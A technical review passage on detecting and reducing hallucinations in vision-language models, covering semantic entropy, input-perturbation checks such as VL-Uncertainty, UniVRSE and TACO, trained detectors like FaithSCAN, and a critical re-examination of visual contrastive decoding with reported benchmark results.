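Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for errors that change from run to run, which they call confabulations, and say explicitly that it doesn't cover answers that are consistently wrong. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "confabulation" for nearly the opposite, a confident error that the model repeats under every rewording and sampling setting they tried. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. When Kim and colleagues re-tested recent hallucination methods on text models, the detectors gave higher scores to answers in which the model openly expressed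 doubt, where the user already has a warning, than to confident errors.

### Better models, steadier errors

The two Aachen models suggest that stable errors won't necessarily matter less as models improve. On the clinical diagnoses, GPT-4o got 70 of 206 right and the newer GPT-4.1 got 71. But GPT-4.1 was much more consistent in its errors, and the strict filter let through 69 of its 135 wrong answers, compared with 15 of GPT-4o's 136.

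Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found a similar pattern in text-only models. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 random samples all had the same meaning as that answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more.

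Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54, around chance or worse, for the self-consistent ones. The second result is close to guaranteed, because the researchers selected those errors for having repeated answers that didn't vary. Other kinds of detector also did worse on them, which is more telling. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small network trained to detect errors from the model's internal states dropped from 0.92 to 0.79 on one set of science questions, even though it doesn't use repeated answers.

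A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore fed the first model's answers to a second model and combined the internal states of both. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors in every case they tested, including from 0.79 to 0.87 in the Llama-3.1-8B example.

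The benefit may be smaller for images, because the models Vo and colleagues tested on altered pictures often made the same errors. Another option is to alter the image between samples so that the runs don't share an identical input.

Newer models can still be repeatedly wrong about medical images. Llorente de Pedro, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy and repeatability of ChatGPT using textual and radiographic data*, gave ChatGPT-5 the clinical notes and X-rays of 30 dental patients and ran each case 30 times. Over 96% of its diagnoses were right, but it could reach them largely from the notes. When it had to list the X-ray findings that supported the diagnosis, experts marked only 4.7% of its answers correct, and in 18 of the 30 cases they marked all 30 answers incorrect.

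That is harsher than it sounds, because an incomplete list also counted as incorrect. On a finer scale that allowed partial credit, the description of the tooth's crown was plainly wrong in all 30 runs for seven patients. The study also compared grades, not wording, so the 30 wrong descriptions for a patient could have been all different or all the same. Semantic entropy would catch them only if they differed.

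### Yes/no questions

The weakness is easiest to see when there are only two possible answers. A model guessing among many diagnoses will often give different answers, but one that habitually answers "no" will do so every time. In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven general and medical models on yes/no questions from three collections, including VQA-Med 2019. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.555, barely above chance. The models were wrong on about 25% of the questions. Reducing the error rate among the kept answers to 10% meant keeping an average of only 14% of all answers, and reducing it to 5% meant keeping less than 4%.

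Wu and colleagues attribute this to stable errors and argue for checking whether an answer depends on the image. The weakness may also come partly from the coarse score. Fifteen yes/no answers allow only eight possible values, from unanimous to an eight-to-seven split, and all unanimous results tie. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 95% will produce 15 identical answers 46% of the time, and one at 99.9% will do so almost always, so a unanimous result can't distinguish between them.

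A developer who can see the model's token probabilities can estimate its uncertainty from a single run. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) did this in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, using a version of the medical model MedGemma that they had fine-tuned for yes/no questions about chest X-rays. They computed the entropy from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". On 861 questions from a collection that the model had not seen in training, this score had an AUROC of 0.862 for detecting errors. Averaging ten runs, each with a few of the fine-tuned weights randomly switched off, gave 0.856. At an error rate of 5%, the single-run filter still let the model answer 88.5% of the questions.

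The score does not explain the whole gap between 88.5% and Wu and colleagues' 4%. The fine-tuned model was wrong only 8.6% of the time before filtering, so its filter had far fewer errors to remove. A wrong answer can also have a high probability, just as it can appear in 15 identical replies. Still, for yes/no questions it makes sense to check the token probabilities before generating repeated answers. This is harder with free text, where the same diagnosis can start with many different words and a single token carries little of the whole answer's meaning.

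## Comparing answers across altered images and questions

Altering the image or the question between runs makes the runs less alike, but what agreement means then depends on what the alteration did.

Some changes to an image or question preserve the right answer, while others destroy the information needed to answer. A red kettle is still red if someone trims the edges of the photograph, tilts it by five degrees or rephrases the question. But if noise hides the colour and the model still answers "red", the answer probably comes from the language prior.

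| | Answers agree | Answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| The change preserves the right answer | The answer is stable, but may be wrong | The model may be guessing |
| The change destroys the information needed | The answer probably doesn't depend on the image | The answer probably does depend on the image |

Consistent answers can still be wrong, as Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2025) found in *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*. For each test question, they briefly adjusted the model's weights to make its answers to several altered versions match. With images restyled as mosaics or in greyscale, for example, Qwen2-VL's consistency rose from 62% to 99%, but accuracy rose only from 21.1% to 22.6%. With rephrased questions, consistency rose from 66% to 94% and accuracy from 67% to 72%.

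### Blurring the image and rephrasing the question

Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, built an early check from changes that preserve the answer:

1. The model answers the original question at a low temperature. This is the answer to be checked.
2. The system blurs the image to five different degrees. A small text model rephrases the question five times, with more freedom each time.
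3. The system pairs the lightest blur with the most cautious rephrasing, and so on up to the heaviest blur with the freest one. The model answers all five pairs.
4. A small language model groups the answers by meaning, and the system computes the semantic entropy.
5. If the entropy is above 1, the system flags the original answer as a hallucination.

The threshold is lenient. With natural logarithms, five answers that split 3, 1 and 1 score 0.95 and pass, while a split of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.05 and fails. The threshold never flags a yes/no answer, and neither does the looser cut-off in the Aachen study.

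Zhang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 or earlier on four benchmarks. They measured how often the check was right about whether an answer was a hallucination. Averaged over the ten models, the results were:

| Benchmark | Plain semantic entropy | VL-Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 65.3% | 71.8% |
| LLaVA-Bench | 62.3% | 72.0% |
| MMMU | 53.6% | 57.9% |
| ScienceQA | 72.8% | 75.4% |

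VL-Uncertainty did better in all 40 comparisons, but this measure makes the gain hard to interpret. If a model is wrong on 75% of questions, flagging every answer as wrong gives a score of 75%. Altering the inputs makes the answers vary more, so the same threshold flags more of them. This alone can raise the score for a weak model. AUROC would avoid the problem because it doesn't depend on a single threshold.

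The gain also depended on which model rephrased the questions. On MM-Vet with LLaVA-1.5-7B, plain semantic entropy classified 158 of 218 answers correctly, and VL-Uncertainty classified 179 correctly using a 3-billion-parameter rephrasing model. With a 7-billion model, the number dropped to 160, and the researchers suggest that the larger model added unnecessary details to the questions. With a half-billion model, it was 111. The researchers compared these settings on the same benchmark, so the 179 probably overstates what a developer would get on new questions.

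### Which changes preserve the answer

In VL-Uncertainty, Zhang and colleagues classify blur, noise and brightness changes as preserving an image's meaning, and rotation, shifting and cropping as altering it. The medical method UniVRSE uses those last three as its mild changes that preserve the answer. Part of the disagreement is about how large the changes are. VL-Uncertainty's tests rotated images by up to 40 degrees, while UniVRSE rotates them by at most 10 degrees and keeps at least 90% of the image area when cropping.

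The classification also didn't predict the results very well. On MM-Vet, blur gave 82.1%, but changing the contrast gave 71.6%, slightly less than shifting the image (72.0%).

Whether an alteration changes the right answer depends more on the question than on the type of alteration. Mirroring a photograph doesn't affect the colour of a kettle, but mirroring a chest X-ray makes a collapsed left lung appear on the right. Blurring the photograph leaves the kettle red but may make the serial number on its label unreadable. Developers therefore have to choose alterations for each kind of question, because a fixed set applied to every input will sometimes change the right answer.

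Rephrasing the question has similar problems. Liu, Xuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation* that two models often misread negative questions such as "Isn't there a ball in the image?", even when they answered the positive version correctly. Disagreement between the two versions is therefore better evidence of how the models handle negation than of whether the image contains a ball.

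A change that preserves the information for people can also remove some of it for a particular model. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) rendered exam questions as images at several resolutions and checked that people could read the text at the lowest one. At that resolution, Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed 57% of the questions correctly, compared with 94% at the highest. InternVL3-14B transcribed 89% correctly at both.

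### Contrasting a clear image with a noisy one

Mild changes to the image or question don't help if the language prior gives the same answer every time. *UniVRSE* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds a noisy copy of the image to test whether the answer depends on what the image shows. The group's earlier method, VASE (vision-amplified semantic entropy), did this for short answers, and UniVRSE extends it to whole reports.

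For a short answer, the system first samples ten answers at a temperature of 1.0, with mild changes to the image. A language model trained to judge entailment groups the answers by meaning, and the system adds up the probabilities in each group to get a distribution over meanings.

The system then does the same with a noisy copy of the image and matches the two sets of meanings, so that "red" in one corresponds to "red" in the other. It contrasts the two distributions:

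contrast = softmax[(1 + λ) · p(meaning | image, question) − λ · p(meaning | noisy image, question)]

Softmax raises e to the power of each value and divides each result by their total, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. The weight λ controls the strength of the contrast, and Liao and colleagues set it to 1. The final score is the entropy of the contrasted distribution, and a high score indicates a likely hallucination. The subtraction resembles the one in contrastive decoding.

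Suppose the only meanings are "red" and "blue", and the clear image gives red 90% and blue 10%. If the answer depends on the image, noise might reduce this to 50% each. With λ = 1, the values before softmax are

red: 2 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.3

blue: 2 × 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.3

Softmax turns these into 83% and 17%, with an entropy of 0.45 in natural logarithms. If the answer doesn't depend on the image, the noisy copy also gives 90% and 10%. The values are then 0.9 and 0.1, softmax gives 69% and 31%, and the entropy is 0.62. Plain semantic entropy is 0.33 in both cases, so only the entropy computed with the contrast distinguishes them.

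The formula behaves differently when the answers to the clear image are unanimous:

| Red on the clear image | Red on the noisy image | Plain entropy | Entropy after the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, every answer is "red" whether or not the model can see the kettle. Because the answers all have one meaning, softmax gives it 100% and the entropy is zero, the safest possible score. The third row looks riskier, even though its answer does depend on the image. The method therefore still misses the most persistent errors, where every answer is the same with both images, although these are the clearest cases of an answer that ignores the image.

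### Results on medical questions and reports

Liao and colleagues tested three medical models on four sets of open questions and two sets of chest X-ray reports. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the three models:

| Test set | Plain semantic entropy | UniVRSE |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 0.746 | 0.772 |
| SLAKE (CT, MRI and X-ray) | 0.681 | 0.695 |
| Path-VQA (pathology) | 0.606 | 0.627 |
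| MIMIC-Diff-VQA (chest X-rays) | 0.557 | 0.570 |
| CheXpertPlus reports, by claim | 0.591 | 0.611 |
| IU X-ray reports, by claim | 0.713 | 0.743 |

UniVRSE did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons on questions, and its average gain over all 12 was 0.019. The exception was MedGemma on MIMIC-Diff-VQA, where both methods were close to chance. The largest gain, 0.044, came from MedGemma on VQA-RAD, the dataset the researchers also used to compare different strengths of noise and mild changes. Without that result, the average gain was 0.017.

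Liao and colleagues also tested the parts separately with MedGemma on VQA-RAD. Mild changes alone left the AUROC at 0.719, the same as plain semantic entropy. The contrast alone raised it to 0.744, and both together raised it to 0.763. The lack of improvement from mild changes alone is a reason to doubt that such changes explain much of VL-Uncertainty's gain, although the two studies used different alterations. It's unclear which images received the mild changes. Liao and colleagues apply the changes to the clear image when they describe the method, but only to the noisy one when they describe the experiment that reached 0.763.

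A report needs more steps because it contains many claims. DeepSeek-V3, a text model, splits the report into claims and writes a question for each, with the claim as the expected answer. The system then compares the answers from the clear and noisy images for each question. A report with 12 claims needs about 240 sampled answers, ten from each image for each claim.

The claim-level score measures how uncertain the model is about the question, but doesn't check whether its answers match the claim. Suppose a report mentions fluid around the left lung and the system asks the model which side the fluid is on. If the model answers "right" all 20 times, the entropy is zero and the claim about the left lung passes. Comparing the new answers with the original claim would reveal the contradiction with almost no extra computation.

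DeepSeek-V3 also labelled claims as hallucinated or not by comparing them with the reference answers. Manual checks of 100 labels in each field found 99% accuracy in radiology and 93% in pathology.

### VASE in another group's tests

In *HEDGE*, Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025) compared VASE with plain semantic entropy under one protocol. They used 451 questions from VQA-RAD and 500 about images from inside the digestive tract. For each question, they collected ten answers using the clear image and ten using distorted copies. They also varied the prompts, models and method of grouping answers, giving 96 comparisons between the two scores.

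VASE had the higher AUROC in 70 of the 96 comparisons, with one tie, and its average advantage was 0.013. Many of the comparisons reuse the same answers with a different grouping method, so they are weaker evidence than 96 separate experiments would be. The result also depended strongly on the model. VASE scored higher in all 32 comparisons with MedGemma and 25 of 32 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only 13 of 32 with LLaVA-Med. Liao and colleagues had reported gains for LLaVA-Med on all their test sets, including VQA-RAD, but they tested the newer UniVRSE and left out yes/no questions.

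The HEDGE experiments also show that VASE may not work for the reason its designers give. When VASE uses one answer from the clear image and one from a distorted copy, its score is zero if the answers match and positive if they differ. Gautam and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.75 in this setting with Qwen2.5-VL on VQA-RAD, so hallucinated answers must have changed under distortion more often than correct ones.

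If the distortion had destroyed the information, correct answers should have changed and hallucinations should have stayed the same, which is the opposite of what happened. The simplest explanation is that the noise was mild enough to preserve the right answer in most images. Its standard deviation was 0.07, probably on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Liao and colleagues used the same value after trying values from 0.03 to 0.09, and detection got worse at the top of that range. VASE may therefore gain at least partly from additional varied answers. Neither study tested this by pooling the clear and noisy answers without the subtraction.

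Using more than 10 to 15 answers from each kind of image improved results only slightly, usually by 0.01 to 0.02 at most. Gautam and colleagues also tried grouping answers with embeddings, which takes one run of a small model per answer instead of an entailment check for every pair of answers. Neither grouping method was better overall, so embeddings are a reasonable choice when entailment checks take too much computation.

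### One small question at a time

A long description can contain one wrong colour among ten correct details, and an entropy score for the whole text doesn't show which part is wrong. Liu and colleagues' method, TACO, splits the description first. For the earlier caption, "A blue kettle stands next to two mugs and a toaster," a text model would write simple yes/no questions such as "Is the kettle blue?" and "Is there a toaster?", then rephrase each one several times.

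The vision-language model answers all the versions, and the system can compare the answers in two ways. If it sees only the text, it measures the share of versions that gave the majority answer. If it has the token probabilities, it weights each answer by its probability:

confidence in an answer = (1/n) × sum of its probabilities over the versions that gave it

Suppose three of five versions give "yes" with a probability of 55% each, and two give "no" with 95% each. "Yes" wins the vote, but "no" has the higher weighted score, 0.38 to 0.33. The text model then rewrites the caption using the selected answers, without seeing the image. The process resembles Woodpecker, except that the model checks itself without an object detector.

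On a test of free image descriptions called AMBER, the voting version gave these results:

| Model | Descriptions with a hallucination, before | After | Objects covered, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.5% | 29.1% | 51.1% | 48.5% |
| CogVLM2 | 50.9% | 36.6% | 61.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.8% | 28.4% | 63.3% | 61.9% |

The loss of real objects is small. The share of faulty descriptions fell by about 41% for LLaVA and 18% for Qwen, which started with the fewest.

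The results on yes/no questions were mixed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the text model and probability weighting, TACO raised LLaVA's average accuracy on POPE from 81.6% to 87.3% but lowered CogVLM2's from 86.4% to 85.6%. On HallusionBench, both models improved, LLaVA from 49.6% to 55.6% and CogVLM2 from 53.1% to 59.3%. Both had answered "yes" too often on that benchmark. TACO corrected this in LLaVA but made CogVLM2 answer "yes" slightly too rarely.

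Rephrasing accounts for only part of LLaVA's gain on POPE. With Claude 3 Sonnet as the text model, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 85.8% without rephrasing and to 87.4% with it. POPE questions are already too simple to split, so splitting did not contribute. Most of the gain probably came from choosing the more probable answer instead of drawing one at random, which a developer can do in a single run. For CogVLM2 on HallusionBench, rephrasing added about three points, from 60.7% to 63.9%.

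### What the checks cost

| Check | Runs of the vision-language model for one answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| VL-Uncertainty | 6 | Answers only |
| UniVRSE, short answer | About 21 | Token probabilities |
| TACO | 1, plus one for each version of each small question | Answers, or token probabilities for the weighted version |
| FaithSCAN | 1 | The model's internal states |

These figures don't include the work of rephrasing questions and grouping answers. For a description with eight claims and five versions of each question, TACO needs 40 extra runs and ten calls to the text model. Developers can run most of these in parallel to reduce the waiting time, but the cost stays the same.

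FaithSCAN checks for hallucinations without needing repeated answers. Tong and colleagues trained a small network to recognise them from signals inside the vision-language model as it produces one answer, including the probability of each word and the internal representations of the image. The vision-language model stays unchanged, but the detector needs training data. The researchers used 2,000 examples from each collection, labelled by a larger vision-language model.

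For Qwen3-VL-8B, they compared it with semantic entropy and with P(True), which asks the model whether its own answer is correct. HaloQuest, one of the three test sets, contains many questions with a false premise. The table gives AUROCs and average times:

| Check | HalLoc-VQA | HaloQuest | VQA v2 | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.559 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 20.3 |
| P(True) | 0.750 | 0.631 | 0.777 | 11.7 |
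| FaithSCAN | 0.739 | 0.829 | 0.695 | 17.4 |

FaithSCAN was much more accurate than semantic entropy here, and Tong and colleagues think the long, detailed answers made grouping by meaning unreliable. However, FaithSCAN took only 14% less time than semantic entropy, compared with 28% less with LLaVA. With the older InstructBLIP, it took 13% longer. P(True) was faster than FaithSCAN and beat it on two of the three collections.

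The trained detector also transferred poorly to other kinds of question. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a detector trained on HalLoc-VQA had an AUROC of 0.412 on HaloQuest, and one trained on HaloQuest had 0.429 on HalLoc-VQA, both worse than chance. A developer would need labelled examples from the intended use to train the detector. The sampling checks need them only to set a threshold.

### Right in one format and wrong in another

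Checks that alter the input without changing the correct answer all assume that a model that knows the answer will give it every time. van Sprang and colleagues tested this assumption with REST, a benchmark that presents the same question as text, as an image of that text, or as a mixture of the two. The questions cover general knowledge, science, word problems and systems of equations. They set the temperature to 0, so random sampling shouldn't have caused the answers to differ, and their main results include only questions whose text the model could transcribe correctly from the image.

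None of the 15 models was fully consistent. The share of questions that a model answered the same way in all three formats ranged from 6.6% for the tiny DeepSeek-VL2 to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. Even GPT-5-mini failed in at least one format on 8.7% of the questions it solved in another. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current leading models may well do better.

A harder version, REST+, compared the text with ten images of it in different fonts, resolutions and colours. The most consistent model, InternVL3-14B, gave the same answer to all versions of a question only 72% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 68% of the time. The font made little difference, but most models did better with coloured text than with black. The colour of the text shouldn't change the answer to an exam question, so a check based on such versions would often give a warning for no good reason.

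The REST results can be used to estimate the number of false alarms. Suppose a system uses the answer to the text version but rejects it whenever the answers to the three formats disagree. For GPT-5-mini, this would reject 9.3% of answers on average. Only about 5.6% of its text answers were wrong, so even if the check caught every wrong answer, at least 40% of the rejections would be false alarms. The actual share is probably higher, because some wrong answers will be the same in all three formats.

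The check would be nearly useless for a weaker model. Phi-4 answered 76.5% of the word problems correctly as text but only 36.7% correctly in all three formats, so requiring agreement would reject more than half of its correct text answers.

Voting across the formats could also lower accuracy. Phi-4 solved only about 55% of the word problems in each of the other two formats, so two wrong answers could outvote a correct one. Most models did best with text, but InternVL3-14B was slightly more accurate with images on three of the four question sets. A developer should therefore measure the model's accuracy on each alteration, using questions with known answers, and leave out of the check any alteration the model handles badly.

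## Subtracting the answer to a blurred image: visual contrastive decoding and its re-examination

VL-Uncertainty and UniVRSE alter the image, let the model answer again and score the finished answers. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced visual contrastive decoding, which works while the model is still writing. At every token, the model scores the possible next tokens twice, once with the original image and once with a copy covered in random noise, and the difference between the two sets of scores helps decide the next one.

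Noise hides the picture, so the model should fall back on its language prior. Leng and colleagues added noise to a photograph of a black banana among other fruit. As the noise increased, "black" became less likely and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green". The method lowers the scores of words that stay likely without a clear picture. *MAD* (2026) states the underlying assumption that words based on the image lose much of their score when the image degrades, while hallucinated words keep about the same score.

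### The formula and the plausibility rule

For each possible next token, the method computes

new score = (1 + a) × score on the original image − a × score on the noisy image

The scores are the raw numbers that softmax turns into probabilities, and a sets the strength of the contrast. Leng and colleagues used a = 1. Suppose someone asks whether there is a toaster in a kitchen photograph, and the original image gives "yes" 2.0 and "no" 1.5. The result depends on what the noise does:

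| | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 2.0 | 1.5 | 62% |
| Noisy image, first case | 2.4 | 1.0 | 80% |
| After subtraction, first case | 1.6 | 2.0 | 40% |
| Noisy image, second case | 1.0 | 1.5 | 38% |
| After subtraction, second case | 3.0 | 1.5 | 82% |

In the first case, the model is more confident that there is a toaster when the image of the kitchen is blurred, so the method treats "yes" as a guess and flips the answer to "no". In the second case, "yes" depended on the clear image, so the subtraction strengthens it.

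Subtraction alone can also promote nonsense tokens. A token that scores −4.0 on the original image and −10.5 on the noisy one ends up with 2 × (−4.0) + 10.5 = 2.5, which is higher than both answers' scores in the first case. The method therefore adds a plausibility rule that keeps a token only if its probability on the original image is at least β times that of the most likely token, with β usually set to 0.1. The nonsense token is about 400 times less likely than "yes", so the rule removes it. On a yes/no question, the rule removes any answer with a probability below about 9%.

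The method needs no training, but it runs the model twice for every token and needs scores for all plausible tokens, which commercial interfaces usually don't provide.

### Gains over random word choice

Leng and colleagues reported higher accuracy on POPE for all three models they tested, by up to 5.8 percentage points. For LLaVA-1.5 on COCO photographs, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 87.7% when the absent objects were chosen at random and from 79.0% to 80.9% when they were chosen adversarially.

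The precision and recall figures in the same results show that, on the adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL became more accurate only because they missed fewer of the objects that were there. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly confirmed about 15% of the absent objects without the contrast and 22% with it, and Qwen-VL's rate rose from 8% to 14%. InstructBLIP improved as intended, with its rate falling from 27% to 20%.

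The comparison was also with direct sampling, where the software draws each token at random according to its probability. The usual alternative for a yes/no question is greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token. The paper's supplement has results for several ways of choosing tokens, using LLaVA-1.5 and random absent objects:

| Choice of token | Accuracy without the contrast | With it | Gain in points |
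|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1% | 88.5% | 1.4 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 85.2% | 87.9% | 2.8 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 83.0% | 87.5% | 4.5 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 79.3% | 87.0% | 7.7 |

With visual contrastive decoding, accuracy hardly depends on the temperature. Most of the gain at higher temperatures comes from recovering accuracy lost to random sampling, a loss that greedy decoding avoids without extra computation.

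Another of Leng and colleagues' tests supports the same conclusion. On the perception questions of the MME benchmark, the plausibility rule affected the total score far more than the strength of the subtraction did. Tightening the rule from β = 0 to β = 0.5 raised the score from 1,299 to 1,474, while changing the subtraction strength α from 0.25 to 1 moved it only between 1,313 and 1,341.

### The 2025 critique

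Yin, Si and Wang (2025) tested these suspicions in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*. (This is a different Yin from Woodpecker's.) They attribute the gains on POPE to the contrast pushing answers towards "yes" and the plausibility rule making random sampling behave like greedy decoding.

They first removed the sampling problem by using greedy decoding throughout. A well-balanced model should answer "yes" to about half of the POPE questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to only 39.2% of the COCO questions whose absent objects were chosen at random. The contrast raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions about images from GQA, the model already answered "yes" 54.0% of the time. The contrast raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

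Noise made the model miss real objects rather than invent likely ones, the opposite of what the method assumes. Given only the noisy COCO images, the model answered "yes" just 28.2% of the time. In another example, it counted four uncut fruits in a clear picture, then three, two and none as the noise increased. Subtracting scores that lean towards "no" pushes the final answer towards "yes", as in the second case of the toaster example.

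If a push towards "yes" explains the gain, then a crude push should work as well. Yin and colleagues tried two. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. Here is the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO:

| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |
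| With the visual contrast | 88.6% | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| With the "yes" prompt | 87.6% | 86.2% | 83.7% |
| With close calls changed to "yes" | 89.6% | 87.3% | 83.6% |

Neither trick uses any information about which answers are hallucinations, yet changing the close calls did better than the contrast in all three columns. A higher POPE score is therefore no evidence that a method detects hallucinations unless the method also beats a plain bias towards "yes". Changing the close calls has the same weakness as the contrast, though. It lowered accuracy to 76.4% on the adversarial GQA questions, where the model already said "yes" too often.

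The other control kept random sampling and the plausibility rule but left out the subtraction. Suppose the right answer is "no", and a model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Ordinary sampling gets this wrong 8.8% of the time. The rule removes "yes", so the model always answers correctly, even though no noisy image is used.

On the random COCO questions, the rule alone raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 83.6% to 85.4%, while the full method raised it to 87.8%. The rule therefore accounts for less than half of the gain on these questions, although Yin and colleagues write that it accounts for nearly all of the gain. The push towards "yes" probably explains the rest of that gain on the random questions, since the share of "yes" answers rose from 39.8% to 46.4%. On the adversarial questions, the rule alone reached 81.8% and the full method 81.1%.

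The contrast also worsened results outside POPE. With greedy decoding, it lowered the MME perception score from 1,475 to 1,390 and raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 21.6% to 25.4%.

Other studies also find that the effect on POPE under greedy decoding is small, but they differ on its direction. *Towards Robust Multimodal Learning in the Open World* (2025) reports that contrast helped with adversarial objects and slightly hurt with random ones, the reverse of what Yin and colleagues found. In *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026), contrast lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy in all three settings, by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Judging by its accuracy and F1, the model in that test was already answering "yes" to about half of the random questions, so there was no shortage of "yes" answers for contrast to correct.

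### Does the correction know which answers are wrong?

A method that fails to raise accuracy can still carry some useful information about hallucinations. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues looked for such information inside LLaVA-1.5-7B in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (July 2026). They tested the visual method and two related methods. Instruction contrastive decoding keeps the image unchanged and adds a misleading instruction to the second prompt. The paper that introduced it, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024), reported an overall improvement of 3.9% over the visual method. Self-introspective decoding computes its second set of scores from only the least important pieces of the image.

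The researchers put 9,000 POPE questions to the model and took the ones it answered "yes". In 3,453 cases the object was there, and in about 260 it wasn't. For each question they measured how far the contrast moved the answer:

margin = score for "yes" − score for "no"

shift = margin on the original input − margin on the degraded input

In the toaster example, the shift is 0.5 − 1.4 = −0.9 in the first case and 0.5 − (−0.5) = +1.0 in the second. If contrastive decoding works as intended, hallucinated answers should get negative shifts and correct ones should not. The AUC in the table is the AUROC, with lower shifts counted as more suspicious:

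| Method | AUC | Average shift, hallucinated "yes" | Average shift, correct "yes" | Hallucinations pushed further towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| Instruction | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| Self-introspective | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

The visual method barely separates the two groups, and its 95% confidence interval includes chance. It also made the model more confident in nearly all its hallucinations. This is partly due to the choice of questions, because noise tends to weaken the model's original answer, and the model had originally answered "yes" to all of these. Over all 9,000 questions the average shift was only +1.23, so the average must have been slightly negative where the model had said "no".

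The instruction method pushes hallucinations in the right direction on average, but only by 0.17, compared with a typical margin of 3.16. Self-introspective decoding has the best AUC and was the only one of the three methods to be more accurate than greedy decoding, at 85.9% against 85.5%. It still pushes most hallucinations towards "yes", but less strongly than it pushes correct answers.

Bendre and colleagues also report that, at every layer of the network, whether an answer was a hallucination explains under 1% of the variation in the visual method's shifts and under 3% for the other two methods. These percentages would be low even for a fairly useful signal, because only 7% of the "yes" answers were hallucinations, so the AUC is a better guide to how useful the signal is.

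The model had information it could have used, since a simple classifier could tell from its internal state at layer 8 of 32 whether the object was present, with an AUC of 0.96. The researchers think the degraded run keeps much of this information too, so it cancels in the subtraction. This explanation fits the instruction method, whose second run still receives the whole image and has an AUC of 0.94. It fits the visual method less well, because noise cut the AUC to 0.78, so the difference between the two runs should have contained some information about the object's presence.

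An AUC near 0.5 might only show that the test is too insensitive to detect a selective shift, so the researchers ran two controls. First, they built an artificial shift from the classifier's estimates, large and negative when the object was probably absent. This shift scored an AUC of 0.89 on the same test. They then added small amounts of a deliberately selective shift to the real one. The test could detect an amount 24 times smaller than the visual method's average shift, so it would have found any selective effect large enough to matter in practice.

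The other control replaced the shift with the same constant for every question. A constant can make the model more likely to answer "yes", but it doesn't depend on the photograph. Accuracy was 86.9% with the best constant, compared with 85.0% for the visual method. The researchers chose that constant using the test questions, which slightly inflates its accuracy. But a constant equal to the visual method's average shift also beat the method, at 86.5%. So varying the shift between questions, which is the purpose of comparing two images, made the answers slightly less accurate.

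### Captions, greedy decoding and random noise

Yes/no questions have a single threshold to move, and captions don't. Bendre and colleagues therefore had three models describe 500 COCO photographs and counted the captions with at least one hallucinated object:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Visual contrast, with the rule | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
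| Self-introspective contrast, with the rule | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Plausibility rule alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding has the lowest rate for every model. For the two newer models, the plausibility rule alone closes more than nine tenths of the gap between random sampling and greedy decoding, and adding the visual subtraction removes most or all of that improvement. For LLaVA-1.5, the rule alone closes a little over half of the gap.

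These contrastive methods still sampled at random, so comparing them with greedy decoding isn't quite fair. When both used greedy decoding, visual contrastive decoding still did worse than the ordinary method. In *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts*, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object rose from 50.9% to 54.6%, and Yin and colleagues found a similar rise.

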